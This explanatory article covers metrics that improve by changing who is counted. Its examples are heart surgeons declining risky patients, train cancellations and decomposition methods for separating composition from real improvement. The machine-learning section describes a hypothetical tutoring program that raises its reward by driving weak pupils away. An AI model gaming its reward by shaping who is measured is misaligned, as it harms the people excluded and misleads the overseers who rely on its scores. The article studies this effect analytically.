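# When optimizing a metric changes the population it measures

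## What does it mean to change the population a metric measures?

Suppose a hospital publishes the death rate of each of its heart surgeons. One surgeon lowers her rate by operating better, while a colleague lowers his by declining the patients most likely to die and operating on the rest as he did before. Both figures are correct, and someone who reads only the published list cannot tell the two improvements apart. Knapton reports in *One in Three Heart Surgeons Refuse Difficult Operations* that Samer Nashef of Papworth Hospital in Cambridge wrote of a survey of 115 specialists, 30% of whom admitted steering high-risk patients towards treatment without surgery to protect their mortality figures.

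A *metric* here is a number that someone computes from a set of cases and uses to judge or reward whoever handles them. Examples include death rates, average exam scores and the share of trains that arrive on time. The *measured population* is the set of cases that count toward the number at a given time. The *agent* is whoever handles the cases, which may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Changing the measured population means changing which cases count. An agent can improve its score this way without handling any case better.

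The arithmetic shows why this is possible. Write S for the set of cases counted and yᵢ for the outcome of case i. An average is then

M = (sum of yᵢ over all cases i in S) ÷ (number of cases in S).

The agent's behaviour may influence both S and the outcomes, but people who use M to grade performance usually treat S as given and attribute any change in M to the outcomes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 patients need an operation. Ninety have a 2% risk of dying in surgery, and ten who are gravely ill have a 30% risk. A surgeon who operates on all of them can expect 4.8 deaths, a rate of 4.8%. If he declines the ten gravely ill patients, he can expect 1.8 deaths among the other ninety, a rate of 2%. If 60% of the gravely ill die without the operation, expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 4.8 to 7.8, even though the surgeon's published death rate falls.

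In 1913 Ernest Amory Codman, a Boston surgeon and an early advocate of publishing results, asked whether too much thought about mortality would stop his colleagues from doing "desperate operations which we should do". He thought even a 50% death rate was justifiable for removing a cancerous stomach, but doubted that any surgeon in private practice had enough reputation to withstand such a figure. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017), which retells the episode, uses the term risk aversion for denying treatment to high-risk patients who might have benefited, out of fear for the provider's reputation or income. The paper adds that a refusal can serve the patient, e.g. when the operation is hopeless or a more capable surgeon is available. Either kind of refusal removes a likely death from the refusing surgeon's rate, so the rate alone can't show whether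 the refusal was right.

### Selection, exclusion and relocation

An agent can act on members of the measured population as they enter or afterward, or it can move what the metric measures to a place where nobody counts it.

*Selection* means taking in cases likely to score well and turning away the others. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) describes an employment office where staff held quick, ineffective interviews when managers rated them by the number of cases handled. After managers rated them by the number of people placed in jobs instead, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help, a practice known as creaming or cream-skimming.

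The favourable cases depend on the metric. If it rewards improvement instead of the final level, the weakest cases may be the best ones to take. Campbell reports rumours that some programmes for disadvantaged pupils taught only the children with the lowest scores on an initial test. A very low score is usually due partly to bad luck, so these children would tend to do better on the second test even if the teaching had no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

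The usual defence against selection is *risk adjustment*, which corrects a metric for how hard the cases were, using recorded characteristics such as a patient's age or other illnesses. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) explain in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* that without this kind of correction, a difference between surgeons in case mix (the blend of easy and hard patients) can be mistaken for a difference in the quality of care.

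*Exclusion* removes a case after the agent has taken it in. Deutsche Bahn, the German state railway, counts a long-distance train as late if it arrives more than six minutes behind schedule, and leaves cancelled trains out of its punctuality statistic. In 2025 the magazine Der Spiegel alleged that the company had cancelled trains that could have run, to improve the figure. One alleged example was the ICE 616 from Munich to Hamburg on September 16. According to Logan's account of the allegations in *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats*, Deutsche Bahn publicly blamed a staff shortage, but the reason given in internal chats was punctuality. Employees told the magazine that this train and another, cancelled at Cologne five days earlier, ran on to their destinations without passengers.

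Deutsche Bahn denied that it generally does this. It defended the two cancellations by saying that passengers had other connections and that it also has to limit the delays one late train causes to others. In a statement quoted in NPR's *Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst* (2025), it added that the allegation rested on chat messages between dispatchers, not on the data behind the statistics. The motive is still disputed, but the counting rule has the same effect whatever the motive. Logan gives the share of long-distance trains on time in 2024 as 62.5%, or five in every eight. If one of the three late trains is cancelled, the share rises to five in seven, about 71%, although no passenger has arrived any sooner.

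*Relocation* moves the measured thing outside the boundary within which it counts. *Notes on Targeting* (2023), a commentary on policy targets, describes emergency departments with a waiting-time target where patients are kept in ambulances outside until the department can start the clock. They wait just as long, but the figure leaves out their time in the ambulance. Unlike a cancelled train, these patients are eventually counted, but with a short recorded wait. The commentary offers no data on how often this happens, so the example only illustrates the mechanism.

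Measured populations also change without anyone turning a case away. People whom a service treats badly tend to stop using it, which removes their bad experiences from the average. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) describes this effect in speech recognition products such as Amazon's Alexa, which understand native speakers better than non-native ones. Suppose a product understands 800 native speakers 95% of the time and 200 non-native speakers 75% of the time, for an average of 91%. If the 200 give up, the average rises to 95%, although the product has not improved for anyone. The paper also mentions university admissions, where a group with low admission rates one year may be discouraged from applying the next and can eventually disappear from the applicant pool. In both examples, people can leave without anyone intending or even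 noticing it.

### Falsified records and teaching to the test

Two better-known abuses of metrics look similar, and an institution that guards against them may still miss a change of population.

One is falsification. Campbell describes police departments whose superiors judged them by clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved. Some officers failed to record citizens' complaints, or recorded them only after solving the crime. Some burglars received lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, on whose fieldwork Campbell relies, believed many of these confessions were false.

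The unrecorded complaint resembles an exclusion because a case that would have lowered the score is left out of the count. But a crime rate is supposed to cover every complaint, so leaving one out makes the record false. A complete independent list of complaints would reveal the omission, though Campbell notes that no such list existed. Deutsche Bahn's rule, by contrast, excludes cancelled trains, so an auditor could check every entry in its punctuality table against the station clocks and find them all accurate.

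The other abuse is teaching to the test. In an experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors taught disadvantaged pupils and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. They taught the answers to specific questions that would be on the final test. The scores still came from the intended pupils, so the population had not changed, but the scores no longer reflected what those pupils knew.

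When the population changes, each measurement can still be accurate. Every patient recorded as a survivor did survive, and a pupil with a high mark may really know the subject. The error is to treat the average over the remaining cases as if it described all the cases the metric was supposed to cover, such as everyone who needed the operation or everyone who bought a ticket. A better test or a stricter audit of the records will not correct this error, because neither brings back the missing cases.

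### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

All these abuses fit a remark by Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. He wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The popular form of *Goodhart's law*, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* traces it to her essay on audit in British universities.

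Goodhart's own case may have involved activity moving outside what the metric counted. According to *Goodhart's Law or duck shoving* (2025), a blog post and so a weak authority on the history, banks responded to official pressure by creating and using financial instruments that the money supply measure did not count. The statistic then lost its value for policy because it missed the activity that had moved to those instruments.

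Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. According to *Campbell's law*, the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. Campbell published his paper in December 1976 but had presented a version at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, so his formulation may well be older than Goodhart's. He called his evidence predominantly anecdotal.

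Campbell's law says that the more an indicator is used to make decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort the process it is meant to monitor. The second half is more useful here. When an employment office creams, choosing the clients who are easiest to place, its placement figure becomes a poor guide to the skill of its staff. But the office has also stopped serving the people it exists to serve, and that harm would remain even if nobody looked at the figure again.

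Neither law distinguishes a change of population from the other ways a metric can go wrong. A population can also shift in response to a measurement or prediction without anyone aiming at a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest road. So many drivers follow the advice that the road becomes congested and the prediction fails, though none of them meant to manipulate anything. The same is largely true of the non-native speakers who abandon a voice assistant.

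### The loop in a learning system

Software can stand where the surgeon or the railway stood, and a few terms from machine learning are needed to describe how.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. A lender's policy could be as simple as approving every applicant whose income is above a certain level. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after acting that represents how well it has done. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In the basic form, the agent gets no information about which action was correct or why a reward was high. A *data distribution* describes how often each kind of case appears in the data. The voice assistant above began with a distribution of 80% native and 20% non-native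 speakers and ended with 100% native speakers.

Much of machine learning theory has treated the data distribution as fixed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, note that the standard formulation assumes a model's predictions cannot affect the process that generates the data. This assumption is reasonable for a program that sorts photographs of galaxies, but much less so for one that deals with applicants, pupils or patients, who can be refused or can leave. The theory of performative prediction drops the assumption and studies models whose deployment changes the data they later receive.

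A hypothetical tutoring program is rewarded for the average exam mark of the pupils still enrolled at the end of term. In the first term it tries various ways of setting exercises, and one produces exercises so hard that many weak pupils quit before the exam. The remaining pupils have a high average mark, so the program receives a high reward, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to choose the same exercises next term. This can happen even if the program has no concept of a weak pupil and no plan to make any leave. The reward is a single number, so it doesn't show whether the average rose because teaching improved or because pupils left.

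The process is a loop because the program's choices in one term affect which pupils are there in the next, and those pupils' marks determine its next reward. The program also learns from their answers, so when few weak pupils are left, it has little data on how to teach them. It may then serve them worse, and more of them may leave. Pagan and Baumann's speech recognition case works the same way. Once non-native speakers have left, the model receives training data only from native speakers and can become even less accurate for the people who left. Pagan and Baumann add that the problem may be hard to detect, since the users who could reveal it no longer supply data.

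In a closely related loop, cases keep coming but the agent observes outcomes only for those it accepts. Pagan and colleagues give the examples of hiring software, which learns about skills only from candidates the employer hired, and lending software, which learns about repayment only from people who received a loan. If the lender accepts an applicant who then defaults, the default appears in its data, but if it refuses a creditworthy applicant, it has no repayment record to show the mistake. Retraining on those data can therefore correct mistaken approvals far more easily than mistaken refusals.

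## How can real improvement be told from a change in who is counted?

A hypothetical hospital ward has 100 patients on its list. Eighty are easy cases with a 2% risk of dying, and 20 are hard cases with a 20% risk. If the ward treats them all, it can expect 1.6 deaths among the easy patients and 4 among the hard ones, a death rate of 5.6%. Instead, it refuses 15 of the hard patients and treats the other 85 exactly as it otherwise would have. It can now expect 2.6 deaths among 85 patients, a rate of about 3.1%. The 15 go to places less able to treat them, where their risk of dying is 30%. Expected deaths among the original 100 rise from 5.6 to 7.1.

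Anyone who knows all this can see that the ward has not improved. A regulator usually knows less, perhaps only the two death rates and some records on the patients counted in each. How much it can work out depends on what those records contain.

### Splitting the change in two

Suppose the records at least sort patients into easy and hard. Write w for a group's share of the cases counted and m for its average outcome, which here is its death rate. The overall average is the sum of w × m over the groups, and the change in it is exactly

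change in the average = Σ (average w × change in m) + Σ (average m × change in w).

Σ means the sum over all groups, and "average" means the midpoint of the old and new values. The first sum is the *within-case effect*, the part of the change that comes from cases doing better or worse, with each group weighted by its size. The second sum is the *composition effect*, the part that comes from a change in which cases are counted. It lowers the overall death rate when a group with a high death rate loses share to a group with a low one.

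In the ward, neither group's death rate changes, so the within-case effect is zero. The easy patients, whose death rate is 2%, rise from 80% to 94.1% of the caseload. The hard patients, whose death rate is 20%, fall from 20% to 5.9%. Multiplying this 14.1% shift by the 18-percentage-point gap between the death rates gives 2.5 points, which is the whole fall in the ward's overall death rate.

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published this formula in 1955. She wanted to know, for example, how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their different ages. The method needs only each group's share and rate, so researchers can use it without seeing individual records, as Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023) point out in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*. This helps when privacy rules keep those records closed.

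A characteristic can strongly predict an outcome and still explain little of the change in that outcome's rate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives the example of race, which may be a significant predictor of whether a person is poor. It may still explain little of the difference between two years' poverty rates, because the racial make-up of the population hardly changed. Similarly, hard patients in the ward die ten times as often as easy ones, but there would be no composition effect if hard patients still made up one in five.

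In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version of the split that uses regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once. They were studying the wage gap between groups of workers. The *Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition* can handle age, blood pressure and a dozen other measurements together, which would make Kitagawa's tables unmanageable. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of it, in which the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are categories and the regression is linear. Economists call the two parts "explained" and "unexplained", and *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) gives "composition effect" as another name for the explained part.

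### When both things change at once

The split is less clear if the ward also improves. Suppose it refuses the same 15 patients but adopts a treatment that cuts the death rate of its hard patients from 20% to 10%. Its overall rate then falls by 3.13 points, to 2.47%. How much of that fall is due to composition depends on whether the analyst assigns the refused patients the old death rate or the new one.

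| Death rates used to value the change in shares | Composition effect | Within-case effect |
|---|---|---|
| Old rates (hard patients 20%) | −2.54 points | −0.59 points |
| New rates (hard patients 10%) | −1.13 points | −2.00 points |
| Halfway between (Kitagawa's formula) | −1.84 points | −1.29 points |

Every row adds up to the same fall, but composition accounts for 81% of it in the first row and 36% in the second. The two changes overlap because the ward turned away patients who would have benefited from the new treatment. Kitagawa also offered a three-part version that reports this overlap as a separate interaction term. Here the interaction term is +1.41 points, the composition effect is −2.54 and the within-case effect is −2.00.

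The choice between old and new death rates can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect of refusing hard patients. If the new treatment had cut deaths among hard patients to 1%, below the rate for easy ones, refusing hard patients would lower the ward's average at the old death rates and raise it at the new ones. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals between men and women in intensive care records. Among patients whose heart rate on admission was moderately high, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points above women's. When the analysis used the relation between admission measurements and death found in women, differences in those measurements added 2.1 points to men's death rate. When it used the relation found in men, they subtracted 0.7 points, a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero.

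Quintero and colleagues repeated the exercise on 139 subsets of the data. With linear regression, at least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets, but only two of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. TabPFN, a much more flexible pretrained model, produced 76 reversals, 19 of them significant, so better modelling doesn't remove the problem. They advise analysts to report both versions. Averaging the two, as Kitagawa's formula does, hides any difference in sign.

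### The same split for individuals

Sorting cases into groups is convenient but not necessary, because the split also works on individual cases. George Price derived the individual version to describe natural selection, and *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) gives the derivation in a few lines.

Let qᵢ be case i's share of the first set of cases and qᵢ′ its share of the second, and let rᵢ = qᵢ′ ÷ qᵢ. Biologists call this ratio relative fitness, because their cases are usually parents and the second set is their offspring. Let yᵢ be the case's outcome in the first set and Δyᵢ the amount by which it changes. The new average is Σ qᵢrᵢ(yᵢ + Δyᵢ). Subtracting the old average, Σ qᵢyᵢ, leaves

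ΔM = Σ qᵢ(rᵢ − 1)yᵢ + Σ qᵢrᵢΔyᵢ.

Since r averages one, the first sum is the covariance of r and y, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. The *Price equation* is therefore usually written

ΔM = Cov(r, y) + E(rΔy),

where E is the average over the first set. The covariance is the selection term. It is negative, and pulls the death rate down, when the cases that keep their place have lower risks than the cases that lose it. The other term collects the changes in the individuals themselves.

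Applied to the ward, with y as each patient's risk of dying, the equation fully accounts for the fall in the death rate and shows that the rate omits the harm to the refused patients. Each patient began with a share of 1/100. The 85 whom the ward kept now each have a share of 1/85, so their r is about 1.18, while the 15 whom it refused have an r of zero. The covariance is −2.54 points, which is the whole fall. *The Price Equation Program* notes that the covariance always accounts for the whole change when no individual's value changes. Here, however, the refused patients' risk rose from 20% to 30%, and that rise drops out of the equation because it is multiplied by an r of zero.

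In Gardner's derivation, every member of the second set corresponds to exactly one member of the first. A ward that sees different people each year would have to pair each new patient with one from the previous year before using the equation. If it pairs them by type, it is comparing groups again. Frank (2026) shows in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that the formulas of Price, Kitagawa, and Oaxaca and Blinder all rest on one elementary rule for the change in a product.

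These formulas don't explain why anything happened. Gardner calls Price's equation an identity that defines selection and makes no prediction about it. Frank adds that causal claims require someone to choose a what-if comparison by deciding what to hold fixed. The regulator can tell from a composition effect of −2.54 points that the ward's patients have changed, but not why. The 15 missing patients might have been refused by the ward, gone to a new clinic across town, or died before they arrived.

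### When nobody recorded the difficulty

The split also relies on the records showing which cases were hard. If the ward's files did not distinguish easy patients from hard ones, all patients would form one group, with a share of 100% in both periods. The calculated composition effect would then be zero even if the mix of patients had changed, and the whole fall would look like better care.

Partial records can mislead in the same way. Suppose a ward records 20 patients as "hard", but ten have a 10% risk of dying and ten have a 30% risk. Doctors can judge the difference at the bedside, but it isn't in the records. If the ward refuses the ten at 30%, the recorded death rate of "hard" patients falls from 20% to 10%, and the ward's overall rate falls from 5.6% to 2.9%. Kitagawa's formula would attribute 57% of the overall fall to the within-case effect, although no patient received better treatment.

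This is a realistic worry in medicine. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, argue that doctors probably know more about their patients than even the most detailed database records. A database may correctly show that a patient has diabetes or heart failure but not how severe it is. The same gap affects any study that uses the decomposition. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, an analysis of ethnic and gender gaps in the United Kingdom, states that its unexplained part includes the contribution of unobserved factors. So it is unsafe to attribute the unexplained part of a hospital's improvement to skill. Better data on the counted patients would help, but some research designs depend less on having it.

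### Following a fixed cohort

A regulator can use a *fixed cohort*, which means listing the patients before the ward can choose among them and following everyone on the list. A death in another hospital or at home counts the same as a death on the ward, so refusing a patient no longer removes them from the figures. In the example, the cohort has 7.1 expected deaths, but would have had 5.6 with full treatment. The regulator can count the deaths without knowing who was hard to treat.

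The ward must not be able to influence who is on the list. If it can persuade family doctors not to refer their sickest patients, it can shape the cohort before the list is drawn up. The regulator also needs outcome data covering people who have left, such as a national register of deaths. If it loses track of them, it is left with more or less the ward's own patient list.

The 5.6 is harder to obtain than the 7.1. A regulator can observe the deaths that occurred, but has to estimate how many would have occurred without the refusals, usually from an earlier cohort or another hospital. That estimate can be wrong if the patients differ in ways nobody recorded. Suppose the next year's list of 100 has only ten hard patients, though nobody records this, and the ward refuses seven of them. Expected deaths in the whole cohort are 4.5, compared with 3.8 if the ward had treated everyone. The refusals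 therefore increased expected deaths, but the ward appears to have improved because the figure was 5.6 in a year when it treated everyone. Randomly assigning patients to wards with and without published death rates would avoid this problem, since chance tends to spread the hard cases evenly, whether or not they are recorded.

### Comparing people with their own past

When an outcome can be measured repeatedly, such as pupils' reading scores each year, an analyst can subtract each pupil's earlier score from the later one and average the differences. Anything that lowers a pupil's score by the same amount each time cancels out, even if nobody recorded it. For example, an undiagnosed reading disorder that lowers a child's score by 20 points in both years doesn't change her gain.

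The method needs at least two comparable measurements of each person, so it can't be used for deaths. It also fails when the unrecorded difficulty affects how fast people improve. Suppose half the pupils in a school gain ten points a year and the other half gain nothing, for an average gain of five. If the pupils who gain nothing leave, the average gain rises to ten, though nobody is learning faster. The leavers have no second score at the school, so the analyst has to find them and test them elsewhere, which means the study also follows a fixed cohort.

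Regression to the mean is another source of error, as with the low-scoring children in Campbell's account. An untreated group with equally low first scores would show how much gain to expect from luck alone.

### Studying a population the agent cannot choose

Dranove and colleagues studied the effects of publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. The vast majority of bypass operations are elective, and surgeons can decline patients, so publication can change who receives surgery. Surgeons have no control over who has a heart attack. Heart attacks are emergencies, and patients who don't die immediately are usually admitted to hospital, almost always the one where they first arrived. The researchers therefore measured outcomes for elderly heart attack patients in general, whether or not they had surgery.

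Earlier studies included only patients who received the operation. Dranove and colleagues consider this a potentially serious limitation, because such studies would miss any harm to sick patients whom surgeons no longer operated on.

The wider population has to be one that the agent's choices could plausibly affect. Elderly heart attack patients are relevant to bypass surgeons because 16% of them had bypass surgery in 1994, and they made up about a quarter of elderly bypass operations. But using a wide population dilutes the effect. If refusals raised the death rate by five percentage points among that 16%, the rate among all elderly heart attack patients would rise by only 0.8 points, and a study would need a large number of patients to detect the change. The result would also describe a state's patients as a whole, without identifying any surgeon who had turned people away.

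Dranove and colleagues compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere, so that a nationwide advance in cardiac care would not count as an effect of publishing death rates. This assumes that no unobserved trend specific to those states coincided with publication. If heart attack patients in New York had been getting sicker in ways the records missed, the researchers would have wrongly attributed the extra deaths to publication.

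### When changing the population is the purpose

Some changes in the population are what the designer wanted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of an alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake and avoid the crash, which changes the data the alarm later receives. Krueger and colleagues call a shift caused by an algorithm's own behaviour an *auto-induced distributional shift*, and stress that such shifts are neither good nor bad in themselves. Grading the alarm by how many of its warnings end in a crash would count every driver who brakes in time as the alarm's mistake.

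Krueger and colleagues contrast the alarm with a news outlet whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. A program that predicts which articles people will click on can then appear to improve, because the remaining readers are easier to predict. They distinguish the two cases by whether the change in the data serves the intended goal. The alarm's effect on its data serves the goal of fewer collisions, but the loss of moderate readers does not serve the goal of predicting existing readers' interests better.

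Refusing patients can also benefit them. In the ward example, suppose the 15 hard patients go to a specialist unit where 10% of them die. Expected deaths among the original 100 then fall from 5.6 under the old arrangement to 4.1. Refusal reduces expected deaths if the 15 face a risk below 20% elsewhere and increases them if the risk is higher, but the ward's own death rate is 3.1% in both cases.

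Dranove and colleagues treat better matching of this kind as a possible benefit of publishing death rates. If sick patients gain more than healthy ones from a good hospital, they have more reason to use the figures to find one. In New York and Pennsylvania, they found both better matching and selection of patients by providers, so a change in one hospital's patients could have come from either.

### Did the original cohort end up better off?

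In most of these cases, an improvement is real if the people who were there before the agent acted, including those who later left, ended up better off than they would have been otherwise. The ward meets this test if it sends its hard patients to specialists, but not if it merely turns them away. The collision alarm meets it when the cohort is all the drivers who have the alarm, not only those who go on to crash. For the news outlet, the answer depends on how the readers who left fared, which clicks don't measure.

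"Better off" in this rule refers to the cohort as a whole, so a good total can hide serious losses for some of its members. Suppose refusing the 15 patients frees enough time for the ward to prevent every death among its 80 easy patients. If each refused patient's risk of dying rises from 20% to 30%, expected deaths in the cohort are 5.5, slightly fewer than before, and the ward still passes. Anyone who applies the rule should therefore also look separately at the people who left.

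A cohort excludes people who enter later. A clinic could improve care for its current patients by refusing new ones, and the cohort's results would not show the harm to those turned away. A reform may also hurt the first cohort but help later ones, and the first cohort's results would miss that benefit. Dranove and colleagues limit their conclusion about published death rates to the short run, and they mention anecdotal evidence that providers took steps to raise quality after publication in New York. A regulator can follow a new cohort each year, but then has to check whether this year's entrants are as hard to treat as last year's.

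A cohort of applicants also leaves out people who never applied, such as the discouraged students whom Pagan and colleagues describe. To include them, the cohort would have to cover everyone eligible to apply, such as all the pupils who finish school in a given year. Many of those pupils would not have applied under any policy, so the effect on the discouraged ones would be diluted and harder to detect, as with the heart attack patients.

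## Do hospitals and job programmes take easier cases when graded on results?

New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for each surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Researchers call these publications report cards. Dranove and colleagues compared the two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994 to test whether report cards changed who had surgery. They used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, on about 1.77 million heart attack patients and 968,000 bypass patients.

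They measured how ill patients were beforehand by each patient's hospital costs in the previous year, and separately by the number of days each had spent in hospital. Both measures are crude, since about 70% of the heart attack patients had not been in hospital that year. But the figures date from before the admission under study, so surgeons had little chance to exaggerate them.

It was unclear when New York's surgeons would have started to react, so the researchers made each estimate twice, first assuming the effect there began in 1991 and then assuming it began in 1993. For Pennsylvania, they assumed 1993 both times.

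### Who had bypass surgery

Between 1990 and 1994, bypass patients' average hospital costs in the year before surgery fell by 7% in New York and Pennsylvania, from $4,850 to $4,511 after inflation. They were flat in the other states combined, and fell by 1.6% in Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. After adjusting for other differences between hospitals and states, Dranove and colleagues estimate that report cards lowered the average prior illness of patients who had bypass surgery by 3.74% to 5.30%, depending on the measure and the start date.

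For heart attack patients, whom surgeons cannot choose, earlier hospital costs instead rose by about 8.5% in the two states and 9.4% elsewhere. The number of elderly people who had heart attacks didn't change in response to the report cards. So a general improvement in older people's health in New York and Pennsylvania does not explain why the bypass patients were healthier.

Surgeons can make their caseload healthier by refusing sick patients or by operating on more healthy ones. In the main comparison, they operated on more healthy ones. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, against an average of 13.1%, and the whole increase came from patients who had not been in hospital the year before. The rate among sicker patients hardly changed. In a comparison with only the three neighbouring states, the rate rose by 0.98 points among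 healthier patients and fell by 0.96 points among sicker ones. The evidence that healthier heart attack patients had more bypasses is therefore stronger than the evidence that sicker ones had fewer.

Surgeons can lower their death rates by operating on more healthy patients, as well as by refusing high-risk ones. A surgeon who expects five deaths in 100 operations and adds 25 patients with a 1% risk lowers the expected rate from 5% to 4.2%, although the first 100 patients are just as likely to die. Both states adjusted their published rates for recorded risks, which would cancel part of this gain, but not the part that comes from patients being healthier in unrecorded ways.

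### What happened to heart attack patients

Among all heart attack patients, with or without surgery, readmissions for heart failure within a year rose by about 0.5 percentage points. Deaths within a year rose by an estimated 0.45 percentage points on a base of 33%, but the evidence for this is marginal, because the estimate was significant only at the 10% level with one start date and wasn't significant with the other.

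Heart failure readmissions rose by about 2.1 points among sicker patients, those who had been in hospital the year before, and fell by about 0.2 among the rest. This gap of 2.3 points is more reliable than the average rise. When the researchers allowed for a separate trend over time in New York and Pennsylvania, the average rise shrank to almost nothing, but the gap stayed the same.

It is less clear how report cards did this harm. In the main comparison, the sicker patients had about as many bypass operations as before. They had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens a narrowed artery with a balloon, but the rate fell by only 1.5 to 1.7 points. Even if every missing angioplasty would have prevented a readmission, that drop is too small to explain all the extra readmissions. Dranove and colleagues also found that patients waited longer for treatment. They suggest that hospitals became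 more cautious about all invasive procedures, and accept that medical practice probably changed in other ways that their data don't show. In New York, public reporting for angioplasty may also have contributed, since the state introduced it in 1991, according to Medical Xpress (2012).

### Why studies of surgical patients found better care

Two earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with large improvements. According to Dranove and colleagues, Edward Hannan's group in 1994 and Eric Peterson's in 1998 both found that bypass patients became less likely to die. Peterson's group found that the death rate within 30 days fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to other states.

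Dranove and colleagues could reproduce this result. When they applied their own method to bypass patients only, deaths within a year fell by about one point. With the same states, years and method, prior hospital costs and deaths moved in opposite directions in the two populations:

| Estimated change relative to other states | Bypass patients | Heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital costs in the year before admission | −3.9% to −5.3% | +1.6% to +3.4% |
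| Readmission for heart failure within a year | +0.1 to +0.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Death within a year | −1.0 to −1.2 points | +0.45 points (marginal) |

Figures for surgical patients alone can't show whether surgery improved or the patients were healthier. Dranove and colleagues conclude that healthier patients explain the fall in deaths, and that report cards did not improve care for people with heart disease.

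Their figures suggest that surgery may also have improved. If the fall in deaths came from a healthier mix of patients, it should shrink when the comparison is limited to patients who were equally healthy on paper. Among bypass patients who had not been in hospital the year before, it was still 0.9 to 1.0 percentage points. Either surgeons were choosing patients who were healthier in ways that Medicare's records didn't show, or some of the improvement was real. The heart attack results don't rule out a real improvement, because most heart attack patients don't have bypass surgery. Operations could have improved for the minority who do while treatment got worse for everyone else.

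Doctors' accounts support the idea that surgeons take easier cases when graded on results. In a survey by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. The survey did not measure how many patients went without surgery, since a less willing surgeon may still operate. But the cardiologists were describing their experience of referring patients, and their answers agree with the surgeons' own accounts.

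Leivaditis and colleagues report in their 2026 review that New York surgeons also said they would be less likely to perform a high-risk bypass than to repair a torn aorta in a patient at equal risk. The state published results for bypass surgery but not for aortic repair. A general reluctance to do dangerous surgery would not explain the difference, since the risk to the patient is the same in both.

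### Sicker patients moved to teaching hospitals

Report cards also seem to have helped more of the sickest patients reach the hospitals best able to treat them. After the report cards appeared, the prior hospital costs of heart attack patients at teaching hospitals rose by about 15% relative to those at other hospitals in the two states. Among bypass patients, prior costs fell by about 19% at non-teaching hospitals and stayed roughly level at teaching hospitals. This interpretation assumes that teaching hospitals provide better care, since Dranove and colleagues could not observe quality directly and used teaching status as a stand-in.

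Some surgeons think publishing results should have this effect, because a surgeon distracted by his own scorecard may not be the best person to operate. O. Wayne Isom, who chaired the heart surgery department at a large New York hospital, told American Medical News (2005) that surgeons who are uncomfortable with high-risk patients should refer them to surgeons who are not.

It is uncertain how much of the sorting came from patients and their doctors reading the figures. Schneider and Epstein found that the published guide to bypass surgery had little influence on cardiologists' referrals. After 20 years of report cards in New York, a survey of 317 cardiologists in the state found that they still did not use the cards to choose a surgeon (Newswise, 2013). But the Commonwealth Fund cites evidence that New York's death rates affected surgeons' market shares. If referring doctors mostly ignored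 the figures, some of the sick patients at teaching hospitals may have gone there because another hospital turned them away, in which case these refusals would have caused both the benefit and the harm.

Dranove and colleagues judge that better matching did not make up for the harm during the years they studied. They see this as a reason to publish results for everyone with an illness rather than only for those who have an operation. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness, and the researchers found no robust change in who had surgery there. Heart failure rates among heart attack patients in those two states fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. This is weak support for publishing by illness, because these reports used less detailed hospital records and the researchers had not expected them to affect treatment much.

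### Angioplasty in later years

Pennsylvania began reporting the results of angioplasty in 2001 and Massachusetts in 2005, following New York. In a 2012 study of Medicare patients, Karen Joynt and colleagues compared these three states with seven of their neighbours. In 2010, 37.7% of heart attack patients in the reporting states had an angioplasty, compared with 42.7% in the others. NEJM Clinician describes the difference as statistically significant after adjustment for risk.

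The gap was widest among the patients most likely to die. According to MDedge, these were patients with ST-elevation heart attacks (usually caused by a completely blocked artery), those whose hearts had stopped, and those in cardiogenic shock, when the heart can't supply the body with enough blood. There was no gap among patients with the other main type of heart attack. A general preference for less treatment in the reporting states would probably have shown up in both types, so fear of a recorded death is the likelier explanation.

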